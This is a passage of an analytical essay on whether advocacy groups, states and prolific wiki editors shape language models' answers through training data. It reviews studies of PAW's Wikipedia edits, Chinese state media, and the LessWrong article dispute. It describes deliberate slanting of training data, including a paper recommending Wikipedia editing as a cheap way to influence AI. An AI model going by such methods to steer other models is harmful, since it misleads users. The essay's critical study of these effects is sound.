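The paper's conclusion that the edits had "no effect on unrelated queries" is slightly too strong. PAW's documents were also significantly more influential than the others on the unrelated questions in four of the five runs, although the difference was 6 to 30 times smaller.

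A more serious problem is that none of the example questions in the paper, which include search phrases such as "Restaurant F animal welfare", has an answer attached. If the full set is similar, MAGIC measured how well the model predicted the questions themselves. Training on sections about how restaurants treat animals would make the model more likely to predict the words "animal welfare" after a restaurant's name. That association is real, but it doesn't show what the model would answer.

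In the last test, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on PAW's 118 sections and another on the 118 unrelated passages. They compared the copies by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text y of n tokens:

perplexity(y) = exp(−(1/n) · log P(y))

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of 10% on average (strictly, a geometric average).

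| Text to predict | Original model | Trained on PAW's sections | Trained on unrelated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare sections | 11.9 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| Unrelated Wikipedia passages | 15.5 | 16.1 | 11.4 |

The model trained on PAW's text had 32% lower perplexity on animal welfare text than the other trained copy, and 29% lower than the original model. The abstract describes this text as "held-out", meaning the model was not trained on it. But the description of the method mentions only the two sets of text that the researchers used for training. If no text was set aside, the table shows only that training on passages makes a model better at predicting them, which is true of any passages.

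Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured prediction, not what a chatbot says in conversation, and that they didn't compare PAW's text with animal welfare text by other people. This missing comparison is the most important one for the question of organised editing. Because the controls were about other subjects, the study can't show whether the model's answers would be different if PAW had never existed and some other editor had written a blander section on the same supermarket's eggs. The researchers rejected earlier versions of the edited articles as controls on the grounds that overlapping content would weaken the separation between the two groups. But without PAW's edits, a model would have been trained on articles like those earlier versions.

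The study suggests that edits adding concrete details may matter most. The documents that ranked highly in most runs gave details such as a dated commitment and the name of the organisation criticising it. Brief statements of a politician's position usually ranked low. This may partly reflect the questions, many of which were about the policies of particular companies.

One of the three authors, Alexa Gnauck, belongs to PAW, and the lead author works at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning. The paper discloses these ties. It also recommends Wikipedia editing to advocacy groups as a cheap way to influence AI, so its authors had a reason to want a positive result. Their measurements may still be correct, and they offer their data to anyone who asks, but their motive is a good reason to give more weight to the paper's list of limitations than to its abstract.

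### The argument about frontier models

Both models in the study are small. Brazilek and colleagues nevertheless argue that PAW's edits have already shaped frontier models, the most capable commercial ones. They accept that a document's influence should shrink as the total amount of training text grows, but expect developers to offset this by giving Wikipedia extra weight. They compare a frontier model trained on 15 trillion tokens with a small one trained on 1 trillion. If the frontier model's developer weights Wikipedia threefold and goes through the data three times, then

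dilution = 15 trillion / (3 × 3 × 1 trillion) ≈ 1.7

Allowing for other factors, the researchers estimate that the effect in a frontier model would be two to five times smaller than the one they measured.

This calculation starts from a wrong premise, because the measured effects came from training on 236 documents, half of them PAW's, and not from pretraining on a trillion tokens. Suppose PAW's 118 sections average 300 tokens each. Even if a frontier model is trained on them nine times, they make up about 320,000 of its 15 trillion training tokens, or 0.000002%. That share is more than 20 million times smaller than PAW's share in the experiment.

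That figure exaggerates the loss, because the relevant number is PAW's share of the text about a specific subject, such as one supermarket's eggs. Nobody has measured that share. Wikipedia doesn't always get extra weight either, as Olmo 3's pretraining shows.

The researchers also argue that trade magazines, newspapers and charities reinforce the edits by reporting the same broken promises. This probably makes a model more likely to learn about the promises, but it also means that the model might have learned about them without PAW. The group's own edits therefore make less difference when there is more corroboration.

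The paper's third argument is that PAW's text appears within articles about well-known companies, so a model should learn to associate those companies with animal welfare. This is plausible, but no experiment in the paper tests it in a large model, so the claim about frontier models is still a hypothesis.

### Chinese state media in the training data

In a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight and colleagues examined a much larger organisation, China's Publicity Department, which writes scripts that newspapers must print. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed such scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They looked for the same wording in nearly 190 million Chinese-language web documents in CulturaX, the open training collection.

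They compared documents by counting sequences of five words. If d(g) and s(g) are the numbers of times that sequence g appears in a web document and in a state article, then

similarity = Σ d(g) · s(g) / (√Σ d(g)² · √Σ s(g)²)

They counted a pair of documents as a match if it scored 0.2 or above. Two documents that each contain 400 distinct sequences and share 80 of them would just qualify. Research assistants read pairs near this threshold and judged that at least 85% involved copying, either of one document from the other or of both from a shared source.

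This measure produced the overall match rate of 1.64% and the rates of 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned leaders or institutions. The researchers point out that the overall rate is 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. The ratio fell to about 12 when they searched for Wikipedia's wording instead of its web address. Even the wording search may understate Wikipedia's weight in training, since many developers add a separate copy of it.

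Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, compared with 8% of all the documents. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a library of online novels. Most matching documents contained only some passages of official wording, and many combined several texts. The list of official sites was incomplete, so the true share is probably higher. Still, other people seem to have spread much of the state's language, and a developer who excluded every official site would keep most of it.

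To find out whether commercial models had been trained on this material, the researchers took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state articles. They gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced something close to the rest. The GPT and Claude models they tested completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. The state phrases had more possible endings than the ordinary ones, which suggests that the result wasn't just due to official slogans being easy to guess. With a stricter definition of a correct ending, the rates fell by about half. Because the researchers chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorise, the rates don't measure how much state media the models were trained on, but they are good evidence that the training data included some.

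### Adding state media to a model

Waight and colleagues then ran an experiment with Llama 2 13B, a model that had seen little Chinese text. They trained each copy of it on one of three kinds of text: scripted news, unscripted news from the same state-controlled press, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They matched the two sets of news articles by topic, year and length. Each copy then received the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had received only the post-training.

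The figure of almost 80% after 6,400 documents comes from this comparison, with scripted articles and questions in Chinese. It measures how often the new model's answers were more favourable to China's government, not by how much. To give some idea of the size of the change, the original model said yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model said China is a democratic country, while the model trained on ordinary web pages still called it autocratic.

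Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, but less so than scripted news. This comparison roughly separates slant from topic. The scripted and unscripted articles covered similar subjects, so scripted news must have had a stronger effect because of how it was written or because of finer differences in what it covered.

The experimental conditions made it easier for the state's articles to influence the model. The researchers trained the model on the articles last, followed only by a short post-training in English. When they translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the effect shrank. They obtained similar results with Llama 3.1 8B. They stress, however, that the experiment demonstrates a plausible mechanism, and that nobody outside the companies knows how closely it resembles commercial training.

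### The same questions in different languages

Outsiders can't retrain ChatGPT with Chinese state media removed from its training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for an indirect sign of that media's influence. A model draws most heavily on text in the language of the question. If state media has affected ChatGPT, its answers about China should be more flattering in Chinese than in English.

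The researchers put questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers to hide which language each had come from. Nine research assistants picked the Chinese answer as more favourable to China 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they picked it 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When a language model was the judge, it picked the Chinese answer more often for larger models, 84% of the time for GPT-4o compared with 73% for GPT-3.5. The researchers found the same pattern with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

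Another possible cause, besides state media, is that people who write in Chinese think better of China than people who write in English do. The researchers' experiment showed that ordinary Chinese web pages also make a model more favourable to China. The two causes are hard to separate because most of those pages were written under the same censorship.

A comparison across countries strengthens the evidence for the state's role. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their official language's speakers, such as Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. They asked two GPT and two Claude models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the local language. The less free a country's press was, according to Reporters Without Borders' index, the more favourable the local-language answers were to its government. In countries with the freest press,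 the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or somewhat less so.

The gap depends on press freedom, which it would not if it came from people everywhere flattering their own country in their own language. The researchers also asked about the United States and China in each language, to check that some languages don't just produce more positive answers about every country. But countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, including wealth and how much their citizens write online. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state media best explains all the results together. They seem right that an effect exists, but its size in commercial models remains unknown.

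### Why volunteers are not a small state

A state has some advantages that volunteers lack. The researchers' collection alone held more than 700,000 articles, compared with PAW's 125 edits. China's government can order newspapers to print its text and delete replies to it. A wiki editor can remove other people's text only on the wiki, and other editors can restore it.

Waight and colleagues note that state media is free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access or are trying to keep AI companies out. Volunteers share state media's advantage, because Wikipedia and most forums are also free. A model may therefore be trained on every forum post about Tellwick but not on a careful, paywalled newspaper investigation of the institute.

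The researchers suggest that an institution will influence models most if it produces a lot of a particular kind of text, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that few others use. They also found signs of this outside politics. In a smaller study of official vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries, models seemed to follow a country's public health advice more closely when its language was largely confined to that country.

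A small group of friends can easily be consistent, but most groups writing in English will lack the other two advantages. A subject as narrow as Tellwick might make up for this, because one critic can dominate it much as a government can dominate a language with few other publishers. Waight and colleagues didn't test this, and the comparison could fail because a language affects every word a model reads or writes, while an institute's name appears only occasionally in otherwise ordinary English text.

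### Political slant in training data

Other researchers have compared the overall slant of training data with the slant of the models trained on it. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the data behind the open models Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 in the pretraining data and 4.5 to 6.3 in Olmo 3's post-training data.

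They then measured the position of each collection on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state:

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

S is the number of documents that support a policy and O is the number that oppose it. If 70 documents support stricter migration rules and 30 oppose them, the stance is 0.4. The researchers measured the models' positions by collecting 2,160 answers to each of 239 policy statements, varying the wording of both the statement and the instructions.

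The models' positions correlated closely with those in the data, averaging 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But each correlation is based on only eight points, one per issue, so the uncertainty is large. For Falcon 2, the estimate was 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, which often failed to give valid answers, the correlation was not statistically significant.

The pretraining collections had nearly identical patterns of positions, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Olmo 3's answers would probably match Falcon 2's data nearly as well as its own. A match between a model's answers and its training data can't show that any particular text gave the model its views, and Ceron and colleagues describe their finding as an association, not proof of cause. They did find that Olmo 3 already leaned in the same direction on these issues before post-training, which makes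 it less likely that post-training alone explains the lean.

The study also doesn't identify who wrote the documents. A collection could lean left to the same degree because a few people wrote a great deal or because many people wrote a little.

### Wikipedia's tone towards public figures

A similar argument about Wikipedia has received much more publicity. *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024) is a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank. Rozado collected paragraphs from English Wikipedia that mention any of 1,628 politically charged terms, mostly names of people and organisations, and used GPT-3.5 to label each mention as positive, neutral or negative. On average, articles mentioned right-of-centre US politicians, judges, journalists and news organisations somewhat more negatively than left-of-centre ones. The same was true of Western prime ministers.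 The report found no such difference for British members of parliament or US think tanks.

Rozado then looked for the same pattern in OpenAI's embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. In embeddings made from Wikipedia alone, the names of left-leaning figures tended to be closer to positive words, and those of right-leaning figures closer to negative ones. The same associations appeared in OpenAI's embeddings, and had a mild to moderate correlation with those in the Wikipedia embeddings. Rozado concludes that Wikipedia has most likely influenced OpenAI's models.

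Newspapers could explain the correlation just as well as Wikipedia could. Wikipedia's editors summarise newspapers, and OpenAI probably trains on newspapers directly. If the press writes more harshly about one party, both sets of embeddings would show it, even if OpenAI had never used Wikipedia. Rozado acknowledges that such a hidden cause is possible. OpenAI's embeddings also came from a model it sells for comparing texts, not from ChatGPT, so the test is weak evidence of what the chatbot tells people.

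Rozado also notes that models don't show strong leanings on political orientation tests after pretraining, but do after post-training. This would be odd if the leaning came from Wikipedia, which is used mostly in pretraining. Ceron and colleagues found a leaning before post-training, though a weaker one. Models answer such questions erratically before post-training, so neither result is firm.

Bayer (2024), in a review also called *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, praises the report for taking most of its terms from existing lists and for publishing its data, but offers several explanations for the slant other than bias on Wikipedia's part. Eight of the ten groups of people and organisations are American, while Wikipedia's editors and readers come from all over the world. If Republican politicians have moved further from the centre than Democrats have, as some political scientists argue,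 they may attract more criticism. Most importantly, Wikipedia's neutrality policy tells editors to represent published views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, so if those sources cover one party more negatively, articles that follow them faithfully will too. Conservatives may reply that Wikipedia's choice of reliable sources is itself biased, and this kind of measurement can't show whether they are right.

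The labels are also rough, and Bayer notes that the report didn't check them against human judgement. The review reproduces the seven labelled paragraphs about one small think tank, the Yankee Institute for Public Policy. GPT-3.5 rated four as positive, including one that just lists the institute among a retired politician's positions. The only one it rated negative says that the institute has clashed with a trade union. None of the seven shows whether experts respect the institute's work, so a measure like this could miss a damaged reputation.

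### What follows for small groups

The two main studies partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Brazilek and colleagues used the writing of a real small group but had no comparison text on the same topic. Waight and colleagues had such a comparison, and their results suggest that a model learns from a text's slant as well as its subject. But they needed thousands of articles, and the 6,400 they used were 54 times as many as the 118 sections that PAW's edits yielded.

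Both studies also suggest that a group mainly influences answers about the subject it writes about. PAW's edits clearly changed answers about animal welfare but hardly changed answers about store numbers. Scripted news changed answers about China much more than answers about other countries. A few volunteers are therefore unlikely to change a model's answers about a large supermarket in general, but they might change its answers about the supermarket's eggs. An institute as small as Tellwick may itself be that narrow a subject, so a few writers might affect a model's answers about the institute as a whole.

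None of these studies shows a small group changing a commercial chatbot's answers. For states, the comparison between languages provided indirect evidence, but that comparison isn't possible for a group that writes only in English. PAW's records show which pages the group edited, so researchers could compare models trained before and after the edits, using similar companies whose pages PAW did not edit as a control. If the answers about both sets of companies changed by the same amount, the models most likely learned about the hens from newspapers and trade magazines.

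## The case of AI safety and the rationalist community

Parts of the AI safety movement have admirers who write about them every day, which few of the supermarkets and restaurants in PAW's records have. They also have critics who have written about them for more than a decade. Prolific writers on both sides may therefore be shaping the movement's reputation.

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of the field's early discussion took place on LessWrong, a forum and group blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer and AI researcher, launched in 2009. LessWrong is the main home of the rationalist community, whose members use ideas from probability theory and psychology to try to reason better. Many of them took up Yudkowsky's argument that a sufficiently powerful AI could wipe out humanity, long before most newspapers discussed it. The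 community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence to decide how to do the most good, and has close ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000.

### Two disputed themes

Arguments over Wikipedia's article on LessWrong have mostly concerned two subjects, Roko's basilisk and neoreaction. The basilisk is a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted in 2010 and Yudkowsky deleted. Roko suggested that a powerful future AI would have an incentive to torture anyone who had imagined it but hadn't worked to create it, so hearing the argument put a person at risk.

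The community and its critics tell this story differently. According to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on LessWrong's sister site, the Alignment Forum, LessWrong users broadly rejected the argument because an AI that already exists gains nothing by carrying out the threat. RationalWiki, a wiki that criticises pseudoscience and fringe ideas from a progressive point of view, has an article with the same title. The opening of a March 2021 copy summarises the thought experiment in much the same way, but next to the summary is a remark by the investor Marc Andreessen that AI experts he knows consider outsiders' "scaremongering" about AI to be lunacy. The remark has nothing to do with Roko's argument, but placing it there encourages readers to judge all worries about AI by that argument.

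Neoreaction is an anti-democratic movement that grew out of a blog started in 2007 by Curtis Yarvin, a programmer. Its connection with LessWrong has some basis in fact. In *Reliable Sources* (2024), TracingWoodgrains, a pseudonymous writer who defends the community, acknowledges that neoreactionaries sometimes posted on LessWrong and that a former employee of Yudkowsky's institute became one. But Yudkowsky condemned the movement, and Scott Alexander, the community's other best-known writer, published a long rebuttal of it. In a survey of LessWrong's members, fewer than 2% called themselves neoreactionaries.

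Most of the dispute is therefore about framing, especially how much space neoreaction deserves. Some readers say this choice affected how they saw the community. One commenter on the essay recalled discovering LessWrong, reading its Wikipedia article and concluding that the site "fixates a weird amount on the basilisk thing". The commenter also mentioned a friend who thought everyone on LessWrong was an idiot because of the basilisk.

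### The charge against one editor

TracingWoodgrains argues in an essay that one person, David Gerard, did much to create this impression. Gerard has been a volunteer administrator of English Wikipedia since 2004 and has made over 200,000 edits to it. He has made about 30,000 edits to RationalWiki, where he is the system administrator. He posted more than 3,000 comments on LessWrong before becoming one of its most persistent critics.

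The essay is an accusation by an interested party. TracingWoodgrains writes that he has "strong opinions about the matter" and values the communities that Gerard criticises. Gerard declined to comment for it. The essay covers a few dozen edits from a very long record, and a different selection might make him look better. But Wikipedia's page histories are public, so anyone can check the edits it describes.

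Part of the accusation concerns Wikipedia's ratings of sources. Gerard often takes part in the discussions that set these ratings, and he has made tens of thousands of edits removing material cited to low-rated sources. TracingWoodgrains argues that Gerard's opinions of sources follow his politics. For example, Gerard added the line "The truth is not in them" about the Huffington Post on RationalWiki, but called the site "perfectly normal" on Wikipedia. He wanted to exclude Quillette and The Free Press, two magazines that often criticise progressive ideas.

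The essay also contains evidence that Gerard couldn't set ratings by himself. He advised editors to avoid Reason, a libertarian magazine, wherever they could, but Wikipedia still rates it as reliable. Other editors shared his low opinion of Quillette. One commenter thought Quillette's rating was mainly due to a hoax it had published and corrected within hours. If so, the standard was harsh but not obviously political.

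The rest of the accusation concerns the LessWrong article itself. A few LessWrong users began writing it in March 2014. That July, Slate published a piece about the basilisk, and another Wikipedia administrator added a section on the basilisk to the article. Gerard began editing the article the next day. Over the following years he removed wording he considered promotional, and in 2018 he deleted news of the site's redesign because it had no reliable source. According to TracingWoodgrains, Gerard edited the article more often than anyone else and added the most substance.

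The article's coverage of neoreaction grew in steps. For years it had only a brief statement that stories about online monarchists and neoreactionaries had mentioned LessWrong. In 2016, Gerard stopped another editor from removing the reference. He added the survey with the 2% figure, but later questioned its reliability and removed it. He also added more sources for the connection and gave neoreaction its own section. Each edit was defensible under Wikipedia's rules, but together they gave readers more reason to associate LessWrong with neoreaction and removed the figure that put the association in proportion.

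The essay doesn't give Gerard's share of the article's text, so it can't support an estimate of the effective number of authors. A program such as WikiWho could calculate his share from the page history, but not the effect of his deletions.

### How many of the sources were independent?

TracingWoodgrains's most serious charge is circular sourcing. The essay lists four sources that supported the neoreaction passage at some point, and the evidence about where each got its information varies a lot.

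The technology site TechCrunch had reported that neoreactionaries occasionally turned up on sites such as Hacker News and LessWrong. TracingWoodgrains considers the report accurate and doesn't attribute it to Gerard.

Another source was an essay about a self-published book on neoreaction. Gerard had said publicly that he spent six months helping to research, edit and publicise the book. Its author thanked him for pointing out sources and cited RationalWiki's article on the basilisk. When the essay appeared, Gerard cited it on Wikipedia. This comes close to the definition of circular sourcing, and the documents behind it are public. But they don't show which of the book's claims came from Gerard, and the book's author may have reached the same opinion of LessWrong independently.

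The other two sources were the right-wing site Breitbart, which claimed that neoreaction had grown out of comments on LessWrong, and the German newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, which made the same connection. TracingWoodgrains suspects that both took the idea from text Gerard had worked on, but this is a guess. The newspaper replied that two editors and a proofreader had read the article before publication, but that the notes for it no longer existed.

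Three of the four sources were independent of Gerard if only the essay about the book depended on him, but only TechCrunch was independent if TracingWoodgrains's guesses are right. Counting the citations would not have shown a reader which was the case.

Claims can also change unintentionally as they pass between publications. Wikipedia's account of the basilisk once reported Yudkowsky as saying that it had given some readers nervous breakdowns. A former Wikipedia administrator checked the three citations and found that none contained the statement. The closest match was a newspaper's report of a rumour that one reader had suffered a breakdown. The rumour seemed to be a distorted version of Roko's remark that the idea had severely worried one person at Yudkowsky's institute.

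Some LessWrong users believe that RationalWiki is behind most of the sensational coverage of their site, though one of them conceded that this would be hard to prove. One participant in a forum discussion estimated from memory that about two thirds of the negative statements came from Gerard and RationalWiki.

### Gerard's defence

When other editors challenged the neoreaction section in 2019, Gerard asked what the reliable sources said about it. He has said more generally that if something is in a reliable source, editors should use that source, and if it isn't, "the real world didn't care". When editors accused him of a conflict of interest in a later dispute, he asked them to show it from his Wikipedia edits, not from what he wrote elsewhere. He also rejected the idea that he was simply the mirror image of the movements' supporters, arguing that someone who advocates a fringe movement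 is in a different position from someone who doesn't.

This defence has some merit. Wikipedia's policy tells editors to report what reliable sources have published, and he hadn't invented the connection. One commenter on the essay argued that the real cause is Wikipedia's design, since an encyclopedia that follows journalists and academics will be wrong whenever they are. If that is right, another editor applying the same rules might have written a similar article.

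But the defence doesn't settle how much space neoreaction deserved. TechCrunch mentioned LessWrong only in passing, as one of several places where neoreactionaries appeared, so a faithful summary might have been just as brief. The defence also depends on the sources having been independent of the editor who cited them. In 2011 Gerard himself had ridiculed Wikipedia's habit of treating newspapers as reliable, saying that anyone a newspaper had ever quoted would know they weren't.

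### What the Wikipedia community decided

In 2019, one editor deleted the neoreaction section and argued that its sources had taken their content from RationalWiki or earlier versions of the Wikipedia article. Gerard called this a conspiracy theory, asked for proof and appealed for support on Wikipedia's noticeboard for fringe theories. The section stayed, but editors did not formally determine where the sources had got their information.

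A later dispute did produce a ruling. Gerard had sent a New York Times reporter a lot of material for an article about Scott Alexander, which appeared in February 2021. He then argued against including criticism of the article in Wikipedia's entry on Alexander, saying none of it had appeared in a reliable source. One critical response had appeared in Reason, which TracingWoodgrains says Wikipedia rates as reliable. Gerard maintained that multiple sources backed up every phrase of the Times article.

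According to TracingWoodgrains, Wikipedia's editors then voted to ban Gerard from editing about Alexander. Under Wikipedia's policy, people involved in a significant dispute with someone shouldn't edit that person's biography. The ban therefore supports the claim that Gerard had a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that what he wrote about Alexander or LessWrong was false. Other editors had defended him in the discussion.

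The essay implies that the ban also kept Gerard away from the LessWrong article. Yet the neoreaction sentence reportedly stayed there until July 2024, apparently about three years after he lost the ability to defend it. Either other editors found it acceptable or hardly anyone was paying attention. Both are plausible on a page about a small community, and both weaken the idea that only his constant presence kept the sentence there.

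### Replies to the essay

Much of the criticism of the essay came from LessWrong's own users. Several objected that it explained Gerard's motives without enough evidence. One called it a thorough account of his editing but wrote that its claims about his state of mind seemed to come "out of nowhere". TracingWoodgrains at first defended this way of telling the story, then called the criticism good feedback. Readers can judge the edits without the claims about motive, because a slanted paragraph has the same effect on a person or a language model regardless of why it was written.

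Another user was uneasy that LessWrong had given such a high score to a story about a bad outsider harming good insiders. Others pointed out that Gerard had been an insider, with far more comments on the site than TracingWoodgrains.

The most substantive disagreement was about neoreaction. A reader of TracingWoodgrains on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that rationalists and neoreactionaries were still separate groups, and pointed to Manifest, a conference that many rationalists had attended, and to an afterparty involving Yarvin. These events are weak evidence about what people on LessWrong believed a decade earlier. But the comment shows that the community's reputation is contested, and that some of its critics have never relied on Gerard.

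Readers can also judge the essay by the standard it applies to Gerard. It is a very long account of one person by a writer who dislikes what he has done, and its full text appears on TracingWoodgrains's own site, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. A chatbot that searched for Gerard's name could retrieve all three copies. Experiments by Metales and colleagues suggest that some models would treat them as three sources that agree.

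### The movement's own prolific writers

The AI safety movement also depends on a small number of authors. Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences, the essay series that gave LessWrong much of its vocabulary. Alexander's essays are the other main influence. Activity on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum is probably as unequal as on other forums, so a few hundred heavy users may have written most of what the movement has published about itself.

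These writers influence models differently from Wikipedia editors. Yudkowsky can't stop a critic from publishing elsewhere, but he can write fifty essays about AI risk for each one a critic writes. Many of the critics are academics or journalists who write about the subject only once. If models learn about AI safety mainly from people who write about it constantly, most of what they learn will come from people who think it is important.

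Members of the movement have also tried to change what wikis say about them. They started Wikipedia's article on LessWrong. In 2014 they tried to add their point of view to RationalWiki's article on effective altruism, but RationalWiki editors, including Gerard, reverted the changes.

In 2025, a LessWrong administrator complained on the forum about another Wikipedia article on rationalists. One passage named Roko's basilisk as an idea that rationalists consider too dangerous to share. The administrator would not edit the article himself, but he asked others to improve it and advised them to read the old talk pages of the LessWrong article to learn which policies and sources to use.

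Staying away from the article was consistent with Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest guideline, and advising people to learn the policies was sensible. But LessWrong users aren't neutral on the subject of their own community. Wikipedia restricts canvassing because a group of sympathisers can make one side's view look like a consensus. An appeal for better edits is less troubling than an appeal for votes, and this one was at least public. Still, if twenty LessWrong users had responded, the page history would have listed twenty new editors, most of whom probably held similar views.

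The same questions apply to editors on both sides. Does the editor have a dispute with the subject, or a stake in it? Would the sources exist without the editor's help? Has the editor ever kept a well-sourced statement that hurt their own side? Gerard once added a survey that undercut the link with neoreaction, but he later removed it. Nobody has done a comparable review of edits by LessWrong's members, so it is too early to conclude that they have been more careful.

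### Whether the text reaches language models

A few people seem to write much of the text about this community on particular pages. Most of that text can reach language models. Developers download Wikipedia's articles directly. RationalWiki publishes its text under an open licence, so even collections that exclude copyrighted pages can use it. LessWrong's posts are free to read, long and mostly written in full sentences, which should help them get through extraction and filtering. Filters that favour discussion, such as the one used for DCLM, would probably keep more of LessWrong than filters that favour textbook-like pages.

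LessWrong almost certainly contains far more text than one Wikipedia article and a handful of RationalWiki pages, but most of the subjects it covers have nothing to do with the site's reputation. A post about statistics may teach a model to associate LessWrong with careful reasoning, but it contains no statement that the model could repeat when someone asks whether the site is respected. An encyclopedia article that describes and assesses LessWrong directly may therefore influence the answer out of proportion to its length.

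### What two models wrote from memory

LLMpedia, the encyclopedia that Saeed and Razniewski had models write without looking anything up, gives some idea of what models have retained. GPT-5-mini's article on LessWrong reports that journalists and scholars have criticised the community's insularity, recruitment and standards of reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2's article also reports criticism of the community's insularity, and of its deference to founders such as Yudkowsky. Neither article mentions Roko's basilisk or neoreaction.

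GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek also wrote LLMpedia articles about related people and organisations. Each wrote an article titled *Eliezer Yudkowsky* and another titled *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. For effective altruism, the closest pair is GPT-5-mini's *Effective Altruism*, about the movement, and DeepSeek's *Centre for Effective Altruism*, about one of its main organisations. The table shows the main criticisms in each article.

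| Subject | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Insularity, recruitment, standards of reasoning | Insularity, deference to founders, speculation, jargon |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Tone, assumptions about probability, forecasts of catastrophe | Almost none, though it calls him "often controversial" |
| MIRI | Speculative focus, lack of transparency, fundraising | Doubtful assumptions about future AI |
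| Effective altruism | Problems of measurement, excessive moral demands, influence of donors | Utilitarian ethics, focus on the far future, the FTX scandal |

None of these eight articles mentions the basilisk or neoreaction. If each model mentioned the basilisk in half of its articles on LessWrong or Yudkowsky, and the articles were independent, all four articles on those subjects would omit it only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). These models therefore probably do not usually mention the basilisk when they describe the site or its founder.

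The models may still have learned about Roko's basilisk. GPT-5-mini's article on effective altruism lists Sam Bankman-Fried among the movement's donors but omits the 2022 collapse of FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange. Newspapers around the world covered the collapse and his fraud conviction, so the model must have trained on a great deal of text about them. Its omission of Roko's basilisk is therefore poor evidence that it never learned about the thought experiment. Asking about it directly would be a better test.

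GPT-5-mini's criticisms also look partly formulaic. In all four of its articles, the critics are mostly unnamed and come from famous universities, newspapers or research institutes. The Brookings Institution, a US think tank, appears in every article, twice as a source of critics and twice as a participant in policy discussions. People at Brookings may have made these criticisms, but the repetition resembles the invented references that Smith and colleagues found. When a model writes that scholars have criticised LessWrong as insular, it may be repeating a real critic's view or following a pattern of ending encyclopedia articles with a paragraph of criticism.

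The criticism of insularity appears too often to dismiss entirely. It is in both *LessWrong* articles and in LLMpedia's article on MIRI under its earlier name, which reports that critics found the institute's culture insular because it centred on LessWrong. Two models from different companies may have learned this from the same critics, or they may associate the word with close-knit communities.

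The clearest sign of a particular author's influence favours the movement. DeepSeek's article on LessWrong describes the practice of "making beliefs pay rent", a phrase from Yudkowsky's essays. It also calls the site "widely considered the birthplace" of organised research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. DeepSeek's article on MIRI calls the institute "pioneering and thought-leading". The articles use the movement's vocabulary throughout and omit its critics' favourite topics.

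There are other possible explanations for this. Hundreds of other people have repeated Yudkowsky's phrase, so the model may have learned it from someone else. LessWrong played a large part in starting the field, so some of the praise is accurate. DeepSeek's articles may also be polite about everyone. A researcher could check this last possibility by comparing them with its articles on similar communities that have no large forum.

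Some errors aren't obviously connected with either side. DeepSeek traces LessWrong's origins partly to discussions of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky began publishing a year after he launched the site. GPT-5-mini names Louie Helm and Brian Tomasik as co-founders of MIRI, which is doubtful, while DeepSeek's article names only Yudkowsky. Like the mixed-up biographies in Grokipedia, these errors are not evidence of lobbying.

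### What a proper test would need

The Wikipedia article reportedly included the sentence linking LessWrong with neoreaction from about 2019 to July 2024. At first sight, this looks like a good natural experiment, because researchers could compare how often models connect the two when trained on data from before, during and after that period.

They would first have to establish from the page history what the article said and when. Because the treatment of neoreaction grew gradually from 2016, a model trained in 2018 would be a poor baseline. Open training data would help with the next step. Olmo 3's copy of Wikipedia, which anyone can search, dates from March 2023 and should contain the sentence. The Common Pile's copy dates from March 2025 and should not contain it. But the Common Pile also includes talk pages, which probably still preserve years of argument about neoreaction.

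TracingWoodgrains's essay is an even bigger obstacle. It appeared in July 2024, the same month the sentence reportedly disappeared. Its author says it takes about an hour to read, and it mentions LessWrong and neoreaction together dozens of times to argue that they were separate. A model trained on data from 2025 might therefore associate the two more strongly than an older model, even though Wikipedia had dropped the connection. Comparing the two models would mix the effect of the removal with that of the essay.

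Hacker News, a technology forum, is a natural control because TechCrunch named it alongside LessWrong. If Wikipedia's article on Hacker News never had a similar passage, researchers could check whether a newer model is less likely than an older one to connect neoreaction with LessWrong, but just as likely to connect it with Hacker News. The comparison would still not correct for the essay's influence, because the essay is almost entirely about LessWrong.

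The researchers would also need far more answers than the single article per model that LLMpedia provides. Suppose that a share p₁ of the older model's answers mention neoreaction, and a share p₂ of the newer one's. With the usual statistical settings, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about

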